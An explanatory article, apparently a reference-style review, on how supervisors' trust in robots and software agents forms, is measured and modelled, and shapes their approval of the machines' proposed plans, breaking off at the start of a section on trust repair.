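# Operator trust and the approval of autonomous systems' plans in remote supervision

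## Remote supervision and the approval decision

In remote supervision, a person oversees a machine from a distance while the machine does the work. The machine may be a robot on an oil platform, a driverless vehicle, an unmanned aircraft or a software agent, which is a program that acts on a computer to pursue a goal someone has given it. Often the machine proposes a plan, which can be a single command or a whole mission, and waits for the person to approve or reject it before acting. This person is the supervisor, called the "operator" in much of the older literature. A software agent's plan is often a single action, and developers call the request for approval a permission prompt.

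The approval step is meant to stop unsound plans before they do damage, but it works only if the supervisor notices that a plan is unsound. A remote supervisor can rarely check every part of a plan and has to take the rest on trust. Supervisors who trust the machine too much will approve bad plans, while those who trust it too little will block good ones or do the work by hand. Much research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, therefore examines how trust forms and whether it matches the machine's reliability.

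### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the idea its standard form, in part through work on undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Under direct remote control, the operator steers continuously, for example by moving a joystick that a robot arm follows. Under supervisory control, a computer steers for a while, sensing, acting and correcting itself, while the operator monitors it and occasionally gives instructions.

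A routine for taking a nut off a bolt, written for a laboratory manipulator of that period, shows the difference. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm made another half turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator wrote the routine, placed the arm on the nut, started the routine and could stop it at any time, but the program determined whether the arm turned again.

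Sheridan, in the undated essay *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Approval is not listed separately, but it becomes its own task once the machine takes over part of the planning, because the supervisor then sets a goal and has to judge the machine's plan. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, treat accepting or rejecting a single proposal as the classical form of supervisory control. They say that the machine in effect makes the choice, and the person can only accept or dismiss it.

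Machines differ in how much they do before a person has a say. The best-known scale of these differences first appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report by Sheridan and Verplank (1978). In its usual form, the scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. At the next three levels, the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels seven to nine it acts first and then informs the person always, only on request, or only if it decides to. At level ten it acts without regard to the person.

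The scale treats automation as one quantity, which is too simple for most real systems. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. An inspection robot can collect and sort its images with no human involvement and still need approval before it takes a step. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

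### Approval by consent and approval by exception

Levels five and six of the scale are the relevant ones for approving plans. At level five, approval by consent, the system acts only after the supervisor says yes. At level six, approval by exception, it acts unless the supervisor stops it in time. In the aviation literature, these are called "management by consent" and "management by exception". In practice, they differ when the supervisor is busy, asleep or cut off and does not respond. A system under consent then waits, while a system under exception proceeds. Approval by consent delays every plan, even sound ones. Approval by exception avoids that delay, but the supervisor must decide when to step in. Early on there is little evidence to justify a stop, and later there may be little time left to make one.

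Airline pilots have worked with both management by consent and management by exception. *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

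Operators who prefer to give consent before automation acts may still approve bad proposals. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances, and each scenario contained a different conflict. In some scenarios the clearance contained two incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automation carried out an acceptable clearance in the wrong way. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

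Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The second cause is a problem for any scheme that relies on consent, because a supervisor needs some idea of what a plan will lead to in order to refuse it on good grounds, and even these professional pilots found that hard to predict. Time pressure makes conflicts harder to catch under consent, and it is also one of the conditions under which pilots would rather give consent up, so neither arrangement looks safe when the supervisor is in a hurry.

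### One plan from proposal to outcome

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor in an onshore control room is responsible for a walking inspection robot on an offshore platform. The robot photographs valves, reads gauges and looks for leaks. It makes its own plans, sends each one to the control room, and stays where it is until the supervisor approves. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, study a similar setting. They examine how people might supervise teams of robots that are meant to keep staff out of danger on offshore energy platforms.

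According to Hastie and colleagues, an interface for robots' plans should show the supervisor the general course of the plan, possible conflicts between robots or between robots and people, and the expected state of each robot along the way, such as its battery charge. Suppose a supervisor on shore asks a robot to inspect the north tower, and the robot plans to walk there from its charging dock, climb to the upper deck, photograph a row of valves and return by the same stairs. The screen would show the route, a list of stops, the forecast charge at each stop, and a warning that a maintenance crew is booked to work on the upper deck.

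The supervisor can check some of this against other records. The valve list should match the inspection schedule, and a call to the platform will establish whether the crew is still coming. The battery forecast is harder to check, because the supervisor can compare it with the forecasts for earlier trips but has no independent way to measure the battery. The supervisor cannot tell from shore whether the stairs are slippery this morning, or whether the planning software overlooked a better route. This resembles the division that Olson and Sarter found in the cockpit. The supervisor can see a conflict between two stated goals by reading them, but a fault in how the machine will carry out a reasonable goal is harder to see, because the supervisor must first work out what the machine is going to do.

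The supervisor then has four kinds of answer:

- Approve. The robot sets off.
- Change. Hastie and colleagues want the supervisor to be able to choose among alternative plans, modify one, approve only part of it, or redefine the goals. Here the supervisor might approve the walk to the tower and hold back the upper deck until the crew has left.
- Ask. One conversational system that Hastie and colleagues describe could explain the behaviour of an underwater vehicle. A user could ask why the vehicle was spiralling up and learn that it was going to take a GPS fix.
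- Refuse. The robot stays in its dock, and the valves wait or somebody goes out to look at them.

Many real interfaces only let a supervisor approve or reject a plan as a whole. A supervisor with a small doubt about one stop must then either ignore the doubt or reject the entire plan.

Hastie and colleagues ran a small study that bears on whether the role of yes-or-no approver itself changes how far people trust the machine. They told 25 people recruited on campus to resolve an emergency on a simulated oil rig within three minutes, with the help of a robot assistant that commanded other robots and was partly controlled by a hidden experimenter. Everyone did the task twice, once choosing which robot to send and where, and once agreeing to each step the assistant proposed. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, but the order seemed to matter. Participants who began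 as approvers later estimated that the assistant would make errors a median of 10% of the time, against 20% for those who began by giving the orders. This difference was on one item of a 14-item questionnaire and emerged only when the researchers split the participants by order, so it is weak evidence at best. The participants were also not trained supervisors, and Hastie and colleagues say that experts might respond differently.

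Once the supervisor on the platform approves the plan, the robot carries it out. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of trust to organise its review of the field. In that model, the outcome depends on both the risk the person took and the machine's reliability, and the person's assessment of the outcome feeds into the next decision. This feedback has two gaps. A refused plan produces no outcome, so the supervisor who rejected the upper-deck plan will not find out whether the robot would have managed it. A good outcome also does not prove that the plan was sound. If the crew happened to be at lunch when the robot came through, the trip looks like a success even though the plan sent the robot into a work area that would normally have been occupied.

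### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

In everyday speech, "the shore supervisor trusts the robot" may mean that the supervisor expects the robot to do well, that the supervisor approves its plans without reading them, or that the robot deserves to be trusted.

*Trust* is an expectation, such as the supervisor's expectation before this trip that the robot will reach the tower and get back without help. Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, quoted by Kohn and colleagues, of trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The supervisor would not need trust if they could verify everything or if nothing could go wrong.

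*Reliance* is what the supervisor does. Approving the trip without opening the route map is reliance, whatever the supervisor believes while pressing the button.

*Reliability* is a property of the machine, the share of the robot's plans or actions that are sound under stated conditions. The conditions need stating because the same robot may plan good routes in calm weather and poor ones in a storm. Reliability is only one basis for trust. Sheridan's essay also lists robustness, familiarity, understandability, a clear statement of intention, usefulness and the user's dependence on the machine, and several of these can change while reliability stays the same.

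*Calibration* is the match between trust and reliability. For example, the supervisor is well calibrated if they expect the robot's storm routes to fail about as often as the routes actually do. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when reliability changes. A supervisor who expects the same performance in calm weather and in storms has poor resolution, even if that expectation is right on average.

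Trusting the robot is also different from judging one plan. The supervisor may trust the robot and still refuse today's trip because crew are on the deck.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits well-defined problems and that researchers apply it beyond them. Judging whether trust matches reliability requires knowing which outputs were correct, and the goals and options have to stay fixed during the assessment. This is mostly possible for a route, since the robot either arrives or doesn't. It is much harder to judge whether the north tower was the right place to inspect on a given morning, because nobody will know what an inspection of the south tower would have found. If Benk and Sokol are right, calibration suits only part of the approval decision, because questions about a plan's execution usually have a right answer but questions about its priorities may not.

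### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe an expectation directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from behaviour. Less often, they use physiological measures such as heart rate and eye movements. Kohn and colleagues catalogued sixteen kinds of self-report and nine kinds of behavioural measure. The most common method was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question.

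The most popular questionnaire with a traceable source is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) reproduces its twelve statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get one score, researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and average all twelve.

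The instrument has weak foundations for such a popular one. The database's expert reviewers gave the original paper six of their thirteen guideline points. The paper does not define trust or report a reliability statistic or a test of validity. Jian and colleagues tested single words during development but published full statements, and they did not report how they derived the statements from the words.

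*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two later studies of the checklist, each with 270 people who read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a medical app. Checklist scores were much higher for systems described as performing well or acting with integrity, and statistical models that included the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to use the system. Participants did not have to approve anything, so the results support the checklist as a measure of attitude but do not show how well it predicts approvals.

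Trust and distrust may also need separate scores. Jian and colleagues placed them at opposite ends of one dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Brühlmann and several co-authors (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. The exploratory analysis in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also produced two factors. On a single averaged scale, a shore supervisor who finds the robot dependable but is still wary of it would get the same middling score as one with no opinion, though the two might treat the next plan very differently.

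Twelve questions also take time, so researchers usually give the checklist after a block of trials or at the end, which misses any changes in between. They can instead repeatedly ask one short question, such as how much the supervisor trusts the robot right now, or whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues note that such ratings can capture trust dozens of times within one experimental block and show how it changes, though a single question that researchers write themselves may be a poorer measure than a tested scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a compromise, a three-item version of the checklist that responded to changes in trustworthiness and predicted intentions much as the full one did.

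Measuring trust through behaviour does not interrupt the work, since the system can log every approval and override as it happens. But the log is hard to interpret because each kind of behaviour has causes other than trust, as the review by Kohn and colleagues shows.

| Behaviour | Usual reading | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a recommendation | Trust | High workload; how risky the situation seems |
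| Checking before answering | Distrust | The time and effort a check costs; too little else to do |
| Stepping in or overriding | Distrust | Confidence in one's own skill; spare capacity |
| Deciding quickly | Trust | The person's way of weighing the options |
| Reacting slowly to an alarm | Trust, because the person was not ready | Evidence for the link is mixed |

The approval rate, the share of plans the supervisor approves, belongs in the first row of the table. It is the easiest number to collect in remote supervision, but reporting it as trust can mislead. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that a person who thinks the system highly trustworthy and one who does not can make the same yes-or-no decision, so the decision alone does not distinguish them. The shore supervisor may approve a plan because the robot has earned their trust, because three other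 robots are waiting, or because refusing would mean sending a crew out in bad weather.

There is a second problem, which is simple arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of plans that are sound, *a* the share of sound plans that the supervisor approves, and *b* the share of unsound plans that the supervisor approves. Then

approval rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

A supervisor who trusts nothing, checks everything and never makes a mistake approves every sound plan (*a* = 1) and no unsound ones (*b* = 0), so the approval rate equals *r*, the share of plans that are sound. A supervisor who approves every plan unread has *a* = *b* = 1 and an approval rate of 1. If 98% of a system's plans are sound, the first supervisor approves 98% of them and the second approves 100%. The approval rate therefore barely distinguishes two supervisors who treat the system very differently, and the difference shrinks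 further as the system improves. The rate can also fall without any change in trust, if the plans get worse and the supervisor notices.

Trust ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes trust and reliance as generally correlated, but how strongly varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites studies in which the two diverged. In one, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and their reported trust differed substantially from their use of that help. The experimenters called this the "trust reliance paradox". The result is less paradoxical if trust is a belief and reliance is an action with several causes.

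*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) repeats the usual advice to collect self-reports and behavioural data together. For plan approval, the log should also record whether the supervisor opened the plan and what they checked. Someone should establish afterwards which approved plans were sound. Refused plans are harder to assess because the robot never carried them out.

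## How successes and failures change trust

A supervisor's trust in an autonomous system changes as the plans they approve succeed or fail. A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. The size of this difference varies from person to person and depends on the kind of failure and the supervisor's past experience with the system. In a few experiments, though, the system's results barely affected people's trust.

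### What trust rests on

In *Trust in automation: Designing for appropriate reliance*, Lee and See (2004) sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. The shore supervisor might know that the inspection robot has finished forty trips without help (performance), that it plans its routes from a laser map of the stairs (process), and that its makers meant it for dry decks (purpose).

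People also use one kind of information about a system to infer another. After forty good trips, a supervisor may infer that the robot's planning method is sound, and a supervisor who understands the method can guess how the robot will handle a staircase it has never climbed. Trust falls when such a guess turns out wrong. Lee and See argue that trust is fairly stable when it is based on several kinds of information but fragile when it is based on only one.

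If the robot stumbles on an icy step, a supervisor who knows that its makers designed it for dry decks can blame the ice and keep trusting it in dry weather. A supervisor who knows only about the forty trips cannot tell which future trips might go wrong for the same reason, and may start to doubt all of them. Lee and See base the point about fragility largely on research into trust between people, so it is less certain for machines.

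Supervisors have some trust in a system before they see its first plan. This trust comes from experience with similar machines, reputation and gossip, and a general tendency to trust, which matters most while the situation is ambiguous. A strong tendency to trust does not necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say the idea needs further study.

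### Experiments with a simulated plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operator could switch between running the process by hand and leaving it to automatic controllers. This setup suits the study of trust because experimenters can see from each switch which kind of control the operator chooses to rely on, and can make either kind fail.

In a 1996 study of a simulated pasteurization plant, Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators who distrusted the automation preferred to do the work by hand. The more operators trusted it, the less they monitored it. Trust may therefore not simply follow results, because an operator who has stopped monitoring will miss some of the failures that should lower trust.

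Muir and Moray expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, which correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination of the same task, their results suggested the reverse order. If that is right, new operators begin with something like faith in the designers, and the machine's record starts to matter to their trust only after they have seen some of it.

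In his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee extended this work with four experiments that tracked operators' trust in the automatic controllers, their confidence in their own manual control, and their choice between the two. Lee and Neville Moray also built one of the first mathematical models of trust over time. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes it as a time-series model in which present trust depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going, and whether the automation has just failed. Because each value of trust depends on the previous one, trust recovers gradually after a fault and remains reduced even once the plant is working again.

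Operators responded differently to the automation's failures than to their own. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances disrupted manual control, very few switched to automatic control, and operators kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. The two cases are not quite equivalent, because operators had no choice but to switch when automatic control was impossible.

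### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's own model shows how a run of successes and failures could add up to a level of trust. It takes its name from the Beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α is a running total of good experience with the machine and β a running total of bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

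trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values and the two amounts differ from person to person.

Suppose a supervisor starts at α = 9 and β = 1, so trust is 0.9. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 5 to β. After ten successes, trust is 19/20, or 0.95. If the next plan fails, β rises to 6 and trust falls to 19/25, or 0.76. Trust then needs 95 successes to return to 0.95 (114/120). If a failure adds only 1, trust falls to 19/21, or about 0.905, and returns to 0.95 after 19 successes.

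Under the formula, if a success adds 1 and a failure adds *w*, it takes *w* × α/β successes to make up for one failure, where α and β are the values just before the failure. Recovery therefore takes longer when failures carry more weight or when the record beforehand was better.

Part of the imbalance between success and failure would exist even if people gave them equal weight, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. When trust is 0.95, with success and failure each adding 1, another success raises it only to 0.952, while a failure lowers it to 0.905. With equal weights, the model is a standard statistical method for estimating a success rate, so a sharp drop after a failure does not by itself show that a supervisor has overreacted.

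Guo and Yang found that most people did give failures more weight than successes, and this has a consequence for calibration. If the machine's reliability stays at *r*, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*f)

where *w*ₛ and *w*f are the amounts that a success and a failure add. With equal weights this is simply *r*. When a failure counts five times as much as a success, a machine that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust of about 0.64, and one that is right 98% of the time with about 0.91. To hold trust at 0.95, the machine could fail only once in 96 plans. A supervisor who has seen every result would therefore still settle into undertrust, if the trust rating is read as an estimate of reliability. People may not mean it that way when they move a slider to 0.64.

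Giving failures extra weight can also be sensible. The model assumes constant reliability, but a robot that has just stumbled may have damaged a leg, in which case the forty trips before the stumble would be poor evidence about the next one.

To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after every one. For each person, Guo and Yang fitted the model with data from the other 38, adjusted it to the person's own first ten ratings and then to every tenth rating, and predicted the rest. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.085 when the model received a rating only every 25 trials.

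The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust responded to results and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end, so a long run of good plans may not raise a similar supervisor's trust.

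The conditions were also easier than those of remote supervision. Each trial either succeeded or failed, and participants learned the result immediately. A supervisor on shore may not learn for weeks that the robot photographed the wrong valve.

### Linear models and intermittent contact

In the Beta model, an old failure stays in the record, although later successes dilute it. Linear models instead keep a fixed fraction of current trust at each step and add the effect of the latest event, so the influence of any single event shrinks over time until it is negligible.

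Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a model of this kind to 11 college students. The students supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves while they kept a cursor on a moving ball. In the fitted model, 92% of trust carries over from one trial to the next, a success on an easy task adds 0.76, and a failure on an easy task subtracts 0.38. Because trust also loses 8% on every trial, a success raises a rating of 7.4 on the eleven-point scale only to about 7.6, while a failure lowers it to about 6.4. After that failure, it takes five successes to bring trust back above 7.4.

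The gap between five successes and 95 shows how much trust depends on whether old results fade, although the 95 comes from invented weights and is not a measurement. If old results fade, a supervisor forgives a failure within a few plans but also gives little weight to a long good record. If they accumulate, a failure after many successes takes a very long time to make up for.

In Guo and Yang's comparison, their accumulating model had an average error of 0.072 on the drone data, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. They think their model did better partly because trust swung widely early on and then settled, which a linear rule cannot reproduce. However, the detector's reliability stayed constant during the hour, which favours a model in which every result has a permanent effect. The ranking might reverse for a machine that improves or wears out.

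Many linear models also apply one coefficient to the machine's performance whether it is good or bad, which forces gains and losses into the same mould. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a "switched" linear model to avoid this. At each step,

next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × performance + *G*

where *A* is the share of trust that carries over, *B* is the response to performance and *G* is a constant. One set of values applies when recent performance falls below a reference level and another set when it reaches or exceeds that level. Further settings near 0% and 100% keep trust within the scale.

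The model also accounts for gaps in contact between supervisor and machine. The machine sends an update only when its status has changed by more than a threshold, and the model registers a new instruction from the supervisor only when it differs enough from the last one. Williams and colleagues propose the same approach for trust, so that a system could track a supervisor's trust without the supervisor having to report it constantly.

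Williams and colleagues collected data from 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The supervisor chose how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation covered ground faster, while a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in trust in steps of 5%, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The researchers measured performance as the recent rate of finding survivors, compared with a baseline from the session so far.

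They then grouped people by how much of their trust carried over in good and in bad periods. They called 59.2% "ambivalent", 32.6% "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and about 8% "optimistic" (slow to lose trust and quick to regain it). These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, although 51 took part. The ambivalent group carried over almost the same share of trust in good and bad periods, but responded about 2.7 times as strongly to poor performance as to good performance.

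The pessimistic group is harder to interpret. Its fitted response to performance is negative in both good and bad periods, which would mean that trust fell as the search went better. The more likely explanation seems to be a weak relationship that the model fitted badly, rather than a real dislike of success. The measure of performance also reflects the supervisors' own choices, because they set the formation. Someone who chose a bad width and found nobody may have blamed the robots, themselves or a lack of people to find in the area.

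When Williams and colleagues used each person's first session to predict the second, the group models had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, they also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because a single session contained too many chance variations that did not recur. A control room might use this by assigning a new supervisor to a group after a short trial. The optimistic group had only four people, however, so its exact values are not reliable.

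### Inferring trust from behaviour

The models described so far all need at least some trust ratings from the supervisor. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, also uses the supervisor's behaviour. As Guo and Yang explain, it treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it from that behaviour and the machine's performance. It does so with a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability estimates in which each step starts from the result of the last.

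A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how a supervisor's behaviour changes the estimate of their trust. Based on the robot's recent results, there is a 70% chance that the supervisor's trust is high and a 30% chance that it is low. A supervisor with high trust steps in on 10% of trips, and one with low trust on 50%. The chance that trust is high and the supervisor steps in is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that trust is low and the supervisor steps in is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the supervisor steps in, the probability that trust is high falls to 0.07/0.22, or about 32%. If the supervisor lets the robot carry on, it rises to about 81%. The updated probability becomes the starting point for the next trip.

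The estimate shares the weakness of behavioural measures in general, since a supervisor who steps in from boredom will send it the wrong way.

OPTIMo had the largest error in Guo and Yang's comparison, 0.139, but this is weak evidence of the original's accuracy. Their version used only the machine's performance and left out the evidence that distinguishes OPTIMo, which is behaviour such as interventions.

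### Which failures cost most

The table shows the Beta model's specific prediction about timing for the same supervisor as before, who starts at α = 9 and β = 1 and weights a failure five times as heavily as a success.

| When the plan fails | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any success | 0.90 | 0.60 | 45 |
| After 10 successes | 0.95 | 0.76 | 95 |
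| After 100 successes | 0.991 | 0.948 | 545 |

An early failure immediately lowers trust far more than a late one, which barely lowers it. But after a late failure, the supervisor takes much longer to regain the old level of trust, because each new success counts for little beside the long record. Guo and Yang saw the first half of this pattern in their data, where most people's trust varied at the start and then steadied.

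In the model, final trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not their order. A supervisor whose robot fails on the first trip and then succeeds a hundred times ends with the same trust as one whose robot succeeds a hundred times and then fails. Order can still matter, because trust after each trip affects whether the supervisor approves the next plan. A supervisor whose trust is at 0.60 may refuse the next few plans, which prevents the successes that would have restored it.

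Failures on easy tasks should in theory reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, because a machine that fails at something that looks simple gives people little reason to expect it to manage harder tasks. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which trust in a target detector fell when it made mistakes on targets that people found easy to identify. Some of this research suggests that difficulty matters much more than whether the mistake was a miss or a false alarm. But what is easy for a person is not always easy for a machine. A supervisor may lose trust in a robot that mistakes a shadow for a hole, even though the robot is excellent at judging slopes that no person could judge from a video.

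Ratings from the students who supervised the shelf robot only weakly support the idea that failing an easy task lowers trust more than failing a hard one. Their trust averaged 6.36 after a failure on an easy task and 6.68 after one on a hard task, compared with about 7.4 after a success on either. But in the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the same ratings, hard failures have a slightly larger effect (−0.43) than easy ones (−0.38). The robot succeeded on 96% of its easy attempts, so the experiment can have included only about a dozen easy failures, too few to show which kind lowers trust more.

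The lowest ratings in that experiment, 6.17 on average, came after trials in which the student had interrupted the robot and done the job by hand, even though the robot had not failed. The students may have interrupted because their trust was already low, or interrupting may have lowered their opinion of a robot they never saw finish. The fitted model provides some evidence that the interruption itself had a small effect.

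There is less evidence than one would expect on how the severity of a failure affects trust. Guo and Yang list the size of a robot's error among the influences on trust, but their model treats all failures the same, whether the robot takes a blurred photograph or falls down the stairs. The natural remedy is to let a serious failure add more to β than a minor one. Guo and Yang leave modelling several levels of performance to future work.

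A supervisor with several robots also has to decide what one robot's failure means for the rest. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how closely trust follows particular parts of a system. When specificity is low, a fault in one robot's camera lowers trust in the whole fleet rather than just in that camera. If the robots on a platform all run the same planning software, a planning error by one of them is good evidence about the others, but a broken leg is not.

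*Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) offers a little evidence from a robot swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate with one another. People judged in three scenarios whether faulty robots were affecting the swarm. In the first, they were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and did not trust a repaired swarm significantly more than a faulty one. In the other two, they were right 96% and 89% of the time and did trust the repaired swarm more. A few faulty robots thus lowered trust in the group when people could see that something was wrong, and trust returned once those robots were gone. However, a swarm moves as a group, and people may judge robots separately when each submits its own plans.

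After a failure, a response from the machine or its makers, such as an apology or an explanation, can also affect how trust recovers.

### First experiences

A first encounter may affect later trust even when nothing goes wrong. In the oil-rig experiment by Hastie and colleagues, people who began by agreeing to the robot assistant's proposals later expected fewer errors from it than people who began by giving the orders. Hastie and colleagues suggest that the assistant showed the first group which actions lead to a successful mission, so they could take over confidently in the second round. If so, a beginner who starts by approving proposals learns how the machine does the task as well as how well it does it.

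The reported test statistic of 429.5 is impossible for 25 separate answers, because their ranks add up to only 325. The researchers must have treated the two questionnaires from each person as if they came from different people, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The idea would be easy to test again with real control-room staff, with half spending their first week approving plans and the other half writing them.

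### When results barely move trust

All of these models assume that people notice how well the machine is doing. A study of military drone operators by Wilson and colleagues makes that assumption look doubtful. Twenty-two US Army operators, averaging about six years' experience, each flew a one-hour simulated mission with a new system that reported enemy vehicles. The system's reports were correct 90% of the time for half of the operators and 70% of the time for the other half. The operators had to check each report before confirming or denying it.

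Afterwards the two groups did not differ on the twelve-statement checklist by Jian and colleagues or on a second standard questionnaire. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect and found a very small one. They had planned for 34 operators, but pandemic restrictions kept them from recruiting that many, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The groups did differ on some single questions. For example, operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that they would believe the system rather than themselves when uncertain. But when researchers compare many single questions, a few will usually differ by chance, so these differences are only weak evidence.

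The operators took part in the evening, after working for twelve hours or more. Among the most tired, trust differed between the two accuracy groups by 5.02 points on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.41 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues conclude that tired operators pay more attention to accuracy, perhaps because checking a poor system takes energy they no longer have. But splitting 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each subgroup on average, so one or two unusual operators could produce this pattern.

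The checking may explain why accuracy made so little difference. An operator who verifies every report loses only some time to a false alarm, and so has little need to trust the system. A supervisor who approves plans without reading them would soon experience the consequences of the same 30% error rate.

In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues asked 20 people to supervise a simulated swarm of 32 robots as it searched for 100 hidden targets. The participants steered the swarm themselves, left it to a search program, or shared control with the program. They moved a slider whenever their trust changed, with a reminder every 30 seconds. Although the screen showed the number of targets found, trust followed results weakly at best. The average correlation between the two was close to zero when people steered or shared control, and 0.14 when the program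 controlled the swarm alone.

In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people's trust followed the swarm's appearance more closely than its success. The most important features were whether the robots all pointed the same way and how widely they were spread. The shore supervisor might similarly come to trust a robot that walks steadily on the video feed, whatever the quality of its photographs. This can be reasonable, because a widely spread swarm covers more ground and a steady walk may be an early sign that a trip will end well. The supervisor is then using process to judge performance before the results arrive, which is a mistake if the robot looks just as steady on the trips that fail.

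People also trusted the swarm more when they had more control over it. Average trust on the scale from −10 to +10 was 5.1 when people steered, 4.0 when they shared control and 2.6 when the program steered. Nam and colleagues think that people disliked having no say, and cite an earlier study in which operators of unmanned aircraft reported more trust under management by consent than under management by exception. Part of the lower trust may have been justified, because the swarm also found the fewest targets under the program, about 56 compared with 74 under manual steering. Trust matched the results a little better among people who did no steering, and Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because they had the most attention to spare for them.

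## Rebuilding trust after a failure

Suppose the inspection robot photographs the wrong valves and the supervisor on shore notices. Before the next plan arrives, the robot or its makers can explain the cause, apologise, promise to do better, show that they have corrected the fault, or reduce the robot's authority. Researchers call these responses trust repair and usually judge them by how far trust ratings rise afterwards. But a supervisor who has to approve the next plan also needs to be better able to judge whether that plan is sound.

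### What each response tells the supervisor

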